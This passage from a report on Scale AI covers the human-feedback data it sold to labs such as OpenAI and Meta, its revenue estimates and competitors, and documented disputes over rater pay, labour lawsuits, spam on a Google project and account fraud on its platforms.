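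Nineteen of these people, about half the team, answered an anonymous survey. Most were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. In the survey for the 2020 experiment, 45% were American.

Seventeen of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair, and all 19 were glad to have done the work. However, contractors who had failed the test or left early probably never received the survey, and the results do not separate Scale's contractors from Upwork's, so the survey is poor evidence of how Scale treated its raters in general.

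### A small team and a very large model

The raters wrote many of the questions as well as the answers. Most people using GPT-3 did not yet phrase their requests as instructions, so OpenAI had to ask contractors to invent some. Raters supplied nearly nine-tenths of the prompts behind the demonstration data:

| Training data | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
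| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The first figure overstates the amount of writing, because the researchers made several examples out of some instructions. The 33,207 ranking prompts understate the number of comparisons, since each prompt came with four to nine answers. Together they produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties.

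OpenAI also changed its instructions to raters during the project. While collecting training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final tests, it told them to put truthfulness and avoiding harm first in most cases, because that was what the researchers really cared about. InstructGPT did well in the tests even though it had been trained with different priorities.

Raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the large version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples to follow. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on standard tests, and it wrote less toxic text only when asked to be respectful.

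As in 2019, the main judges came from the same suppliers as the people who had trained the model, and many had helped train it themselves. The closer supervision makes a hidden shortcut less likely this time, and the second group of raters gives some independent support. Even so, the comparison measures what this fairly small group of contractors liked, not whether the small model knew more than GPT-3.

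Two other results mattered to companies deciding what to buy. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, excluding the cost of raters and experimental runs. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, both free to any developer. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections consisted mainly of tasks with answers that a computer could check, such as classifying text, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with writing and ideas.

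This was strong evidence that human judgments were worth buying, but weaker evidence that buyers needed Scale's large workforce and fast software, since OpenAI had needed only about 40 people and had managed them itself.

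## 2023 to early 2025: growth after ChatGPT and the client base

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in much the same way as InstructGPT, at the end of November 2022. Scale announced on 10 January 2023 that it was laying off a fifth of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI unicorn ScaleAI, valued at $7.3 billion, lays off 20%* (2023). VentureBeat's *AI may be red hot but Scale AI layoffs send shivers* cited a report that the company had 700 employees, so roughly 140 people lost their jobs. Some apparently found out when they could no longer use their computers.

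In Scale AI's *Company update*, Wang blamed himself for the job cuts. He wrote that he had hired aggressively because he expected the growth of 2021 and 2022 to continue. Scale had about 450 staff in February 2022 and grew by more than half in less than a year. Then its clients in e-commerce and consumer technology, which had done well during the pandemic, struggled. Wang also mentioned strong early demand for Scale's new generative AI products (services for models that produce text or images), but this was not enough to prevent the cuts.

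Generative AI accounted for 90% of Scale's business by May 2024, according to *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation* (Goldman, 2024).

### Why chatbot developers kept ordering

ChatGPT showed how many people wanted to use a model trained with human feedback, and other developers hurried to build their own. Most said little about the data they bought. Meta published a fairly detailed account in *Llama 2* (2023), one of the best public examples of what a large buyer wanted.

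Meta started with demonstration data from public collections, but found much of it too repetitive or poorly written. It got better results after setting aside millions of these examples and buying a much smaller number through vendors, stopping at 27,540. By then, a check of 180 examples had shown that the model's own answers were often about as good as those people had written.

Meta put more of its effort into preference data and collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. Anthropic's two public comparison datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness, had 166,353 comparisons in total.

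Meta kept collecting comparisons of its latest models' answers because preference data go out of date as a model changes. Its reward models were also still improving with more data, so it had good reason to keep buying.

This was good for Scale's sales but less good for its margins. Unlike a software company, which can sell the same program to every customer, Scale had to pay people again for each order. It couldn't simply sell one lab's comparisons to another, even with permission, because they concerned answers from the first lab's model. Interconnects questioned whether such a business could become much more profitable as it grew.

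Interconnects also suspected that data written by models would eventually cost a hundredth as much as Scale's. Wang instead expected a mixture of human and model work, and told Goldman that human experts would still have to check what the models produced. During its work on Llama 2, Meta stopped buying demonstrations once its model could write them about as well as people did. This supports Interconnects' view for ordinary writing, and it meant that Scale needed to sell work that models still did badly.

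### Outlier and the harder tasks

Scale created Outlier in 2023 to meet demand for people with specialist knowledge, Xiaote Zhu wrote in *A New Era of Outlier* (2024). Zhu, who had run Scale's generative AI operations, became the platform's first general manager in November 2024. She wrote that Outlier had paid tens of thousands of people hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous year. Remotasks continued to work for carmakers, but Fast Company Middle East described it as the smaller of the two platforms.

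In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, a Scale rater read four short texts and picked the best. Outlier recruited lawyers, accountants, poets, mathematicians, linguists and academics with doctorates. *From MIT dropout to AI mogul* (Ngo, 2025) listed tasks such as writing haikus, summarising news and making up stories in Xhosa and Urdu. In another kind of task, a model drafted a research paper and people improved it. Clients also wanted worked solutions in mathematics and programming. For these, a rater might have to find the error in a model's proof and write the correct steps.

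This work was much more expensive. Goldman found job listings that offered about $30 to $60 an hour. If a mathematician earned $40 an hour and took half an hour to write a solution, it would cost $20 in wages before Scale paid anyone to check it. Interconnects obtained a price list from Scale in which basic written answers were fairly cheap, while a scientific report cost a great deal.

The move towards written solutions was compatible with Meta's decision to buy fewer demonstrations, because the two changes affected different subjects. According to Interconnects, by the time Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, the best models were more reliable than people on all but the most specialised topics, so the market for ordinary written answers was shrinking. Thomas Scialom, who led this stage of training at Meta, said he would spend his whole data budget on preferences. Interconnects still predicted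 that labs would need human writing to teach a model something new and difficult.

Ranking responses had also become harder. If a model writes two proofs, one correct and the other tidier but with a mistake, a rater who can't follow the argument will probably choose the tidier one, and the reward model will learn to score neatness above correctness. Hiring more raters with the same knowledge won't help much.

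Meta also asked its raters for more detail. They wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and then said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or hardly better at all. Meta used these grades to alter the usual loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer) − m)

The margin m is larger when the rater sees a big difference between the two answers. If m is 1, for example, equal scores give a loss of 1.31 instead of the usual 0.69, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly. Meta found that the margin helped most when one answer was clearly better.

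Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the rater's choice 81% of the time when the rater had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% of the time when the rater saw almost no difference, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. As models improve and both answers are good, more comparisons are likely to be close, so developers need harder questions or better-informed raters to learn much from them.

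For Llama 3, Meta had raters improve some of the answers they had chosen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the resulting order as edited, then chosen, then rejected. Each such task yields three comparisons, because the edited answer ranks above both of the others and the chosen answer ranks above the rejected one. It also gives the developer a better answer than any its model wrote for that prompt, if the rater did improve it.

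Specialist work also gave clients more reason to care who the raters were. Zhu said Outlier was testing a feature called Expert Match, which would let clients search for contributors, screen them and invite them to a project. Clients who used it would take over part of Scale's role in choosing who supplied the data.

### What each lab bought

In 2024 Wang claimed that nearly every major language model was "built on top of our data foundry", his name for Scale's business. Scale's client list was impressive, but it is much easier to confirm that a lab used Scale than to find out what the lab bought.

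OpenAI's papers describe the labels and raters it got from Scale up to 2022. Goldman listed OpenAI among the companies whose models Scale's specialist workers were helping to train and test in 2024. OpenAI was still a customer in June 2025, according to *Meta in talks for Scale AI investment that could top $10 billion* (Carnevali, Ghaffary and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI later said that Scale had supplied only a small part of its data.

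In August 2023, OpenAI also announced that it was working with Scale as "a preferred partner" for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. The service was for companies that wanted to adapt GPT-3.5 to their own work by training it further on their own examples. It was not an order for data to train OpenAI's own models. Scale would help customers prepare the data and test the result, as it had already done for Brex, a company that issues corporate credit cards. The data belonged to the customer, and OpenAI promised that nobody would use them to train other models.

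In 2023, OpenAI named Scale a preferred partner for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, in effect recommending it to business customers. Scale AI's *OpenAI Names Scale as Preferred Partner to Fine-Tune GPT-3.5* (2023) called the arrangement a strategic partnership. The announcement shows that OpenAI trusted Scale's work, but it does not show how many human judgments OpenAI was buying for ChatGPT.

Meta had been a customer since 2019 and had confirmed its relationship with Scale by June 2025, when it announced its investment. The two companies had also worked together on Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model for military use.

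Scale may well have supplied a large part of the Llama data, and Interconnects used the Llama 2 order to explain where Scale's money was coming from. Meta's papers don't confirm this, however. *Llama 2* mentions that several vendors helped collect the data but names none of them, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also credits no particular company for its preference data. The 1.4 million comparisons indicate how much data Meta wanted, but the papers don't show how many of them Scale's raters made.

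A contractor told The Information, a technology news outlet, about a workshop in Austin, Texas, where about 50 of Scale's contractors worked on a project for Google's chatbot Bard. They wrote answers to prompts and reviewed one another's work. Google doesn't seem to have described this work publicly at the time. In 2025, Business Insider examined project files that Scale had left open to outsiders, which are further evidence that Google was a client. Google also employed some raters directly, according to Interconnects.

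Those files are also the best evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was buying training work from Scale. Because they came from Scale's own projects, they are more convincing than a customer's name on a sales page, but they don't show how much xAI spent.

The evidence on Microsoft is thinner. Carnevali and colleagues named it as a customer, and Outlier said on a 2026 version of its website that the platform trained AI for OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Neither explained what Microsoft had bought, and Microsoft does not appear to have said. Scale could have been labelling data for Microsoft's own models, testing them or helping with business software.

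Some of Anthropic's founders had worked with Scale on the early experiments at OpenAI in 2019. Goldman and Garfinkle (2025) report in *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* that Scale went on working with both companies, and Goldman included Anthropic in her 2024 list. By early 2024, however, Anthropic was also using Scale's rival Surge AI. Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez found ordering human data from Surge almost as easy as starting a job on a computer cluster. It is unclear how Anthropic divided its spending between the two suppliers.

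Cohere, a Canadian company that makes language models for businesses, is also on Goldman's list. Sawhney and colleagues say that Cohere and Anthropic used Scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but give no details of the orders. Cohere does not seem to have confirmed the orders publicly.

Scale could work for so many competitors partly because it did not sell a leading language model. Wang described the company as "neutral across the entire ecosystem". But some of its clients were becoming shareholders. Meta bought half a million shares in the 2024 funding round, and Carnevali and colleagues say that Microsoft invested too. A small stake would not necessarily give either company access to a rival's data, but it meant that some of Scale's owners were already competing with its other clients.

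### Revenue, run rates and forecasts

Scale was a private company, so most figures for its sales come from its executives, unnamed sources or outside analysts. Some of these figures are revenue, which is what a company earned over a period, while others are run rates, which project a recent month or quarter over a full year. A run rate can be far higher than actual revenue when sales are growing fast.

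| Period | Figure | What it measures | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $750 million | Run rate | Two unnamed people, in a Forbes report quoted by Interconnects |
| 2023 | $760 million | Estimated run rate | Sawhney and colleagues |
| January to June 2024 | Almost $400 million | Sales | Unnamed people, through The Information |
| End of August 2024 | Nearly $1 billion | Run rate | Scale, according to Sawhney and colleagues |
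| End of 2024 | $1.4 billion | Run rate that Wang expected in May | Goldman |
| 2024 | $870 million | Revenue | Carnevali and colleagues |
| 2024 | $950 million | Outside estimate | Sawhney and colleagues |
| 2025 | $2 billion | Sales that Scale expected | Carnevali and colleagues |

Goldman used the term "annual recurring revenue" for Wang's figures. Software companies use the term for subscriptions, where customers pay the same fee every year unless they cancel. Scale's clients often bought data in batches. They might well order again, but a lab that changed its plans could stop ordering.

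The Information reported that sales nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. That implies sales of a little over $100 million in the first half of 2023, or about $17 million a month. Sawhney and colleagues estimated sales of about $290 million for all of 2022, or $24 million a month. Sales may have fallen around the time of the layoffs, as Wang's explanation would suggest, or the two sources may have counted differently.

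Scale then grew very quickly, reaching a run rate of $750 million, or about $62 million a month, by late 2023. If monthly sales had risen steadily from $17 million in the middle of the year to $62 million in December, Scale's 2023 revenue would have been about $340 million. This is a rough estimate, but it is less than half of $750 million, so it would be misleading to call the run rate Scale's revenue for that year.

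The 2024 figures are more consistent. If Scale earned almost $400 million in the first half and $870 million in the full year, it earned about $470 million in the second half. That is an annual rate of about $940 million, close to the figure Scale reportedly gave in August and to the outside estimate of $950 million.

It also means that growth had slowed sharply, with sales only about 18% higher in the second half of 2024 than in the first. To meet Wang's forecast of $1.4 billion, Scale needed $117 million of sales in December, but it averaged $78 million a month in the second half. Unless sales jumped at the end of the year, he missed the target by a wide margin. To reach $2 billion in 2025, Scale would have had to grow by 130%.

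Wang had also expected Scale to be profitable by the end of 2024. The company would not say whether he meant profit under normal accounting rules or a measure that left out some costs.

In May 2024 the venture capital firm Accel led a $1 billion funding round that valued Scale at about $14 billion, nearly twice the 2021 figure. Amazon and the investment arms of the chipmakers Intel and AMD joined as new shareholders. The valuation rose because Scale was selling much more. It was about 19 times the revenue run rate of late 2023, down from about 40 times annual revenue in 2021.

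By early 2025, Scale was discussing a tender offer that would let existing shareholders sell their shares at a valuation of $25 billion. This was about 29 times its 2024 revenue and 12.5 times its forecast revenue for 2025.

### Was Scale dominant?

Scale was the best-known data vendor and probably had the broadest public list of clients. Interconnects, writing about the industry in 2024, treated Scale as the incumbent and the other companies as challengers. The newer vendors got some of their first business from buyers Scale had turned away, which suggests that Scale had more demand than it could meet, at least for a time.

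Surge AI, however, probably had more revenue than Scale. Edwin Chen founded Surge in San Francisco in 2020, and its revenue reportedly reached $1.2 billion in 2024. Chen had built the company without outside investors, and it had much less need to publicise its growth. Surge had only about 110 employees in 2025, compared with around 1,200 at Scale, although both companies relied on far larger numbers of contractors. Surge's revenue figure also comes from press reports rather than published accounts, so the exact gap is uncertain.

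The gap is wider for language-model work, because Scale still labelled images for carmakers and sold software and AI services to the US military and other government agencies. If generative AI made up 90% of Scale's $870 million in revenue, it brought in about $780 million. Surge's reported revenue was about one and a half times that. If all of Surge's revenue came from language models, Scale had at most about 40% of the market.

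Invisible, Prolific, Toloka, Labelbox and Appen also sold human data or the tools to collect it, and some labs hired raters themselves. If the reported revenues are roughly right, Scale's actual share of the spending must therefore have been lower than 40%.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of a vendor's influence on the models. A vendor that sells expensive proofs by mathematicians can earn more than one that sells a larger number of quick comparisons. Neither Scale nor Surge published how many judgments it delivered, so Scale could have supplied more than Surge while earning less. Scale could also have been the main supplier for one lab or subject without leading the whole market.

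The big labs do not seem to have depended on a single company. Surge's customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all of which had used Scale. Ryan Kolln, the chief executive of Appen, told Goldman and Garfinkle that developers benefited from using vendors with different specialties. A second supplier also gave a lab an alternative if the first was full, raised its prices or delivered bad work.

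Using several vendors could affect the model as well as the price. Meta found that different vendors and labelling platforms led to "markedly different" performance in the models it trained on their data. *Llama 2* gives no figures for the difference, so readers cannot tell whether Scale's raters made the model better or worse than another company's would have.

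## Who did the judging: workers on Remotasks and Outlier

Vendors' data may differ partly because vendors hire different people and pay them differently. Scale's workforce changed as its main business shifted from data for self-driving cars to data for chatbots. Most of its early raters did piecework on Remotasks, often from low-wage countries. From 2023 Scale recruited graduates and specialists through Outlier, many of them in the United States and Europe, and advertised much higher pay.

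The work on the two platforms overlapped. In early 2024 Remotasks still offered copywriting and AI model training as well as media labelling, according to NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site*. Scale AI also stressed RLHF in a September 2023 statement about Remotasks. Some of the people who judged text for chatbots were therefore probably paid Remotasks rates.

### Piecework on Remotasks

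The figure of 240,000 workers in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela comes from outside analysts, Sawhney and colleagues. It has no breakdown by country or education, and it leaves out India, where Remotasks also recruited. According to the news agency AFP, the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that data labellers in general are mostly between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education.

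Remotasks paid its workers every Thursday and told them, "You're paid per accepted task." A worker whose task failed a check could get nothing for it.

On 28 August 2023 the Washington Post published an investigation into this work in the Philippines, based on interviews with 36 current and former Scale freelancers. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the investigation found that the workers often earned less than the minimum wage and that Scale routinely delayed or cancelled their payments. The Post also reported that rates had dropped as Remotasks expanded into India and Venezuela and more people competed for the same tasks. Some tasks ended up paying less than a cent, and some workers received a few percent of what they had expected.

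Scale AI said in a statement ten days later that its economists reviewed pay every quarter, taking account of local rent, healthcare and transport, and that it worked with the Global Living Wage Coalition. Most workers were part-time or adding to another income. In an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 of them, nearly 75% rated their experience four or five out of five, and over 80% rated the platform's flexibility at least four.

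Both accounts could be true. Thirty-six interviews can show that payments went missing, but not how often. Scale surveyed far more people, but the published results cover general satisfaction and flexibility, not pay. Even in those results, over a quarter of respondents gave a score of three or less, which would be more than 60,000 people if the same share held for all 240,000 workers. The statement gave no pay rates and did not mention late or cancelled payments.

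Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and a social science centre in Berlin, gave Remotasks one point out of ten in July 2023 (Fairwork, 2023). Fairwork awards up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and a platform can earn the second point in a category only after earning the first. For pay, the first point requires paying on time for all completed work, and the second requires ensuring that workers earn at least the local minimum wage.

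Fairwork gave Remotasks one point, for limiting overwork and excessive competition, because Scale had a team that suggested new jobs to people based on their profiles. A month later, the Post reported that competition had pushed some rates below a cent. Fairwork may have given the point for having a policy, regardless of how well it worked.

Fairwork withholds a point when it finds no reliable evidence that a platform meets the standard, which does not prove that the platform broke it. But the researchers found no evidence of a minimum-wage policy at Remotasks. Scale could have responded by publishing the pay analyses it described in September.

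Remotasks' Fairwork score changed little from year to year. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New Fairwork study exposes the precarious working conditions of online work platforms* lists it at two out of ten in 2022. Fairwork (2025) gave it two again, with one point for limiting overwork, one for health and safety, and still none for pay. Other platforms that sold labelling also scored badly. In 2023, Appen scored three and Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored zero.

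For the 2023 ratings, Fairwork also surveyed 250 workers in 51 countries who used Remotasks or one of four similar platforms. On average they earned $50.30 for a 23.5-hour week, or about $2.15 an hour. More than a quarter of those hours were unpaid, spent mainly looking for tasks and taking qualifying tests. They earned about $2.92 per paid hour. Fairwork gave no separate figure for Remotasks. At one cent per label, a worker would have to finish a label roughly every 17 seconds to earn $2.15 an hour.

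### The withdrawal from Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan

Remotasks told its Kenyan workers by email that it was "discontinuing operations" in the country from 8 March 2024, had taken them off their projects and would pay them for completed work (quoted in Wanga, 2024, *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*). The email gave no reason. Workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access the same month, according to a Rest of World report that Jon Gold summarised for Computerworld.

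The company's explanations varied. Gold's article mentions security protocols and an administrative error. Scale told AFP that people in Kenya had broken its rules and that it had paid for all completed tasks.

Some Kenyan workers say they lost money they had already earned. Okinyi (2024), who had worked for Remotasks himself, interviewed several of them for *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*. In December 2023, AirTM, the service they used to receive their pay, said it was investigating money from Remotasks, and they could not withdraw their earnings. AirTM later froze their accounts, claiming the funds had been obtained improperly, and sent the money back to Remotasks. One man could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Another had been counting on the money for his sick child's medical bills.

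Scale's statement that it paid for all completed work might be consistent with this, if it paid the money into AirTM accounts and AirTM then returned it. The two sides would then disagree about whether these workers had broken the rules, and neither has published evidence that would settle it. Okinyi campaigns for data workers and looked for people the closure had affected, so the interviews don't show how many others lost money.

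These complaints are separate from the better-known reports about Kenyans who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling abusive text for OpenAI. Those workers worked for another company, Sama, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

### Graduates and specialists on Outlier

In September 2025 Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that the company had hundreds of thousands of contributors. About 15% of them held doctorates, 25% had master's degrees and around 60% had at least a bachelor's, according to TBPN Digest's *Scale AI interim CEO Jason Droege* (2025). If the first two groups don't overlap, another 20% had only a bachelor's degree and 40% had no degree at all. (Nearly 90% of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey had one.)

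Droege was describing Scale's whole network, so the share of graduates on Outlier alone may have been higher. He was also counting people, who do very different amounts of work. If a mathematician grades two proofs a month while someone without a degree compares answers for 40 hours a week, the person without a degree supplies far more of the data.

Most of what is known about working on Outlier comes from its contractors. Two reporters interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier or its competitors for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, including Outlier contractors in Portugal, Germany, the UK, the US, Argentina and India. Workers were not always from the country listed on the account they used. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes account owners in the US and Europe who hired people elsewhere to do the tasks and split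 the pay with them.

It is hard to tell from Scale's own figures what a typical contributor earned. Zhu's claim that Outlier had paid hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of thousands of people in a year could mean an average of $2,000 or $45,000 each. The table compares rates that Outlier advertised or allegedly promised with what some contractors said they made. The American who said he had been offered $25 to $40 is Steve McKinney, whose claim appears in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

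| Outlier contractor | Pay per hour | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in biology, Malay or programming in Spanish | $30 to $50 | Job listings, through AFP |
| McKinney, in the US | $25 to $40 | His account of what Scale promised, through Virginia Lawyers Weekly |
| Literature student in the UK | $15 | Starting rate, through AlgorithmWatch |
| Worker in Germany | $7 | Own estimate with unpaid work included, through AlgorithmWatch |
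| Worker in the US | Under $5 | The same |
| Language worker in Portugal | About $4 | The same |

Unpaid training accounts for some of the gap. In three months, the literature student did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training for Outlier. Counting the training hours, the $15 rate falls to $11.25, below the UK minimum wage. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. Other contractors said Outlier didn't pay them for most meetings either.

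Work was also irregular. One contractor in Portugal would get an email around 1 a.m. announcing new tasks, which were gone by the time they woke up. Some people stayed up all night to get tasks.

Outlier could also remove people suddenly. A man in India spent about five hours a day for three days comparing pairs of answers from two models. He had earned $20 to $30, or no more than $2 an hour, when Outlier suspended his account and told him he had broken its policy. He says he got no proper explanation and no pay.

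People with a grievance may well be more willing to talk to reporters, so these interviews are better evidence of what could happen on Outlier than of what usually did. Other contractors liked the work. Gabriela Sanders, a former elementary school teacher, told Fast Company Middle East (*How Scale became the go-to company for AI training*) that she trained models for about 40 hours a week and fitted the work around her family.

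Scale acknowledged some of the problems. Zhu told the magazine that a fast-growing platform always has them, and in November 2024 promised faster support and clearer information about pay, including letting contributors see their rate while working. Zhu also said that support staff now resolved 90% of questions about pay within three days. AlgorithmWatch later asked Outlier about its interviewees' complaints, and Outlier replied but did not answer the specific questions.

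### How pay could affect the judgments

Pay can affect the data by giving raters an incentive to work in a particular way. The pay rules are fairly well documented, but their effect on the ratings is mostly inferred.

Someone paid per accepted task makes

hourly earnings = p × q × 60 / t

where p is the pay for a task, q is the share of tasks that pass the check and t is the number of minutes each one takes. Suppose a comparison pays $2. A careful rater takes 12 minutes, has 95% of the work accepted and makes $9.50 an hour. A hurried one takes five minutes, has only 80% accepted and makes $19.20. The check would have to reject about 60% of the hurried work before it paid to be careful, unless Scale removed the hurried rater altogether.

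Scale itself described how its raters in OpenAI's 2019 experiment worked out that they could earn more by always picking the longest text. That was one project with a simple task. Lawyers and mathematicians on Outlier may have responded to similar incentives in the same way, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Outlier often paid by the hour, which should have given people less reason to rush, but it paid the full rate only up to a time limit. After that, contractors told AlgorithmWatch, they could continue at a lower rate or give up the task. On some projects, anyone who hadn't finished when the extra time ran out got nothing. A teacher with a doctorate described reworking a document for two hours after the system flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one, couldn't find the other and was about to lose the pay for the whole task.

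These rules probably lead raters to check less. Suppose a task pays $30 an hour for the first hour and $10 an hour for the next 30 minutes, but pays nothing at all if the rater takes longer than that. After 85 minutes the rater has earned about $34. Spending ten minutes checking a doubtful citation would exceed the limit and forfeit all of it, so most people would submit the answer without checking. Raters who write their own questions also have a reason to avoid ones that take a long time to check, although hard questions may be what the client is paying for. The time limits are documented, but both effects are inferences.

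Fear of removal could do more damage to preference data. Contractors describe losing their accounts suddenly, and Okinyi's interviewees complained that the automated systems grading their work were biased. Some raters may well have chosen the answer they expected a reviewer to want. In the earlier example, the 25 raters out of 100 who prefer answer B may also pick A if they expect reviewers to side with the majority and can't afford to lose the work. The client would then receive 100 votes for A, even though the vendor hadn't rejected anyone's work.

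Raters need to think about what a reviewer would say when a client wants them to follow its guidelines, but doing so does harm when the client wants to know what the raters themselves prefer.

A lab could test whether the way workers are paid affects their choices by giving the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups, one paid per task and one paid by the hour with no limit. OpenAI's switch to hourly pay in 2020 is the closest thing to such a test, but OpenAI changed too many other things at the same time to isolate the effect of pay.

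### The lawsuits and the Labor Department inquiry

Former workers took several of these complaints to court. In October 2024, a suit in federal court in California accused Scale, Outlier and the staffing firm HireArt of dismissing more than 500 people without the legally required 60 days' notice, according to AlgorithmWatch.

That December, McKinney sued Scale in San Francisco on behalf of himself and other contributors. *Scale AI Misclassifies Workers*, a statement by his lawyers at the Clarkson Law Firm, accused the company of evading labour law by treating its raters as independent contractors. McKinney said in the complaint that Scale moved workers to lower-paid projects without notice, reduced or refused their pay when a task ran over its time limit, and monitored them with software that took screenshots. He also said he had received only part of the pay he was promised.

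The case turned on what California calls the ABC test. The law presumes that a worker is an employee, with a right to the minimum wage and overtime, unless the company can prove three things:

- The worker is free from the company's control.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent business of the same kind.

King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by a law firm that represents employees, says the complaint focused on the first two. The second looks especially hard for Scale, since its data business consisted of selling what raters produced. Scale also told clients that it tested raters, watched their work and removed people who fell short. A court could treat these checks as control, which may have weakened Scale's position on the first.

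Two more suits followed in January 2025. In one, an annotator from San Diego said that Scale had not paid for overtime or rest breaks. In the other, Outlier contractors said they had suffered psychological harm because the company had them write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without enough support.

The US Department of Labor had also been investigating Scale. It dropped the inquiry on 9 May 2025, the same day another former worker sued the company, Gazetteer SF reported. The woman, who said she had been a full-time employee, claimed that Scale's tracking software left out time spent in meetings and on phone calls, and that the company had discouraged her from recording overtime. The department's decision was not a ruling that Scale had paid people correctly, and the private cases could continue.

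Scale settled McKinney's case for $12.5 million before trial, while denying wrongdoing. The settlement covers people who did this work for Scale, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem or HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. King & Siegel say the San Francisco court gave it preliminary approval, but the court does not appear to have given final approval by October 2026.

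The settlement amount is about 1.4% of Scale's reported revenue for 2024. If 10,000 people were eligible, they would get an average of $1,250 each before any legal fees. Because the case never went to trial, the court did not decide whether Scale's raters were employees, so the company could go on calling them contractors. The settlement covers only pay and working conditions, and gives nothing to people who worked from the Philippines or Kenya. Nobody seems to have reported an outcome in the psychological-harm case.

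## Reported failures of quality control and confidentiality, 2023–2025

In June 2025, just after the Meta deal, Inc. magazine reported that a Scale project for Google had filled up with junk work. The same month, Business Insider found that anyone with the link could open confidential files belonging to Scale's clients.

### Spam on the Google project

Blum's investigation for Inc., *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*, drew on Scale's internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Scale was supposed to staff a project called Bulba Experts with specialists who would help train Google's AI systems. Landymore summarises the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors from Remotasks and Outlier sent in large amounts of what the documents call spam: "writing gibberish,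 writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

Reviewers can spot gibberish quickly, but wrong information is harder to catch because they have to know the subject. Reasoning copied from a chatbot may be correct and well written, so a reviewer could easily approve it.

A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved this work, told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager said Scale's allocations team, which assigned contributors to projects, once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team, and these contributors spammed every task. The manager also said there were too few staff to track down spammers. Another former contributor said that people without the right qualifications had made a lot of money.

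The figure of 800 is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show what share of the project's workers were spammers. But the account fits the incentives of piecework. In the earlier example of a $2 comparison, a check had to reject about 60% of hurried work before workers earned more by being careful. A team with too few reviewers could not have rejected nearly that much. Other workers said they had lost pay for honest work, so Scale seems to have penalized some good work as well as accepting spam.

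Scale's countermeasures were fairly crude. In memos and guidelines, it told staff to turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Remotasks closed in Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024, near the end of the period Inc. covered, and Scale told AFP that people in Kenya had broken its rules. Spam may have been one reason for the withdrawal, though Scale has not said so. A country ban shuts out every honest worker there, and some of the people Scale had caught came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

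Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. It said the documents showed it had safeguards to find and remove spam before work went to customers. Google, which stopped working with Scale after the Meta deal, does not seem to have commented publicly on the findings.

The documents are good evidence that Scale's managers thought they had a serious problem, but a company that was successfully filtering out spam would also have written memos about it. The dispute is over how much spam reached Google, and neither company has published a figure.

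### Accounts for sale

Even a careful check of a worker's degree is of little use if someone else does the work. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake accounts on data-labelling platforms. About 40 have since been removed for breaking Facebook's rules. Internal records showed that Scale had been fighting this kind of fraud and had restricted users from some countries.

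AlgorithmWatch tested how the trade worked. A reporter posing as a Spanish resident met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. The man connected through a residential proxy, which makes a user appear to be at a private address in another country and is harder to detect than a VPN. Outlier sent a code to the reporter's Spanish phone and then asked for a photo of an identity document. The reporters stopped there, so the test doesn't show whether Outlier would have approved the account.

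The man claimed to get ten accounts ready for work every day, but sellers' claims are not very reliable. Another seller took $100 from the reporters, demanded $50 more and never handed over the account.

Scale's defences caught some people. A Kenyan who managed a team of raters complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out how it had found them. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor had to pass an identity check before starting work, and that it watched for suspicious behaviour afterwards.

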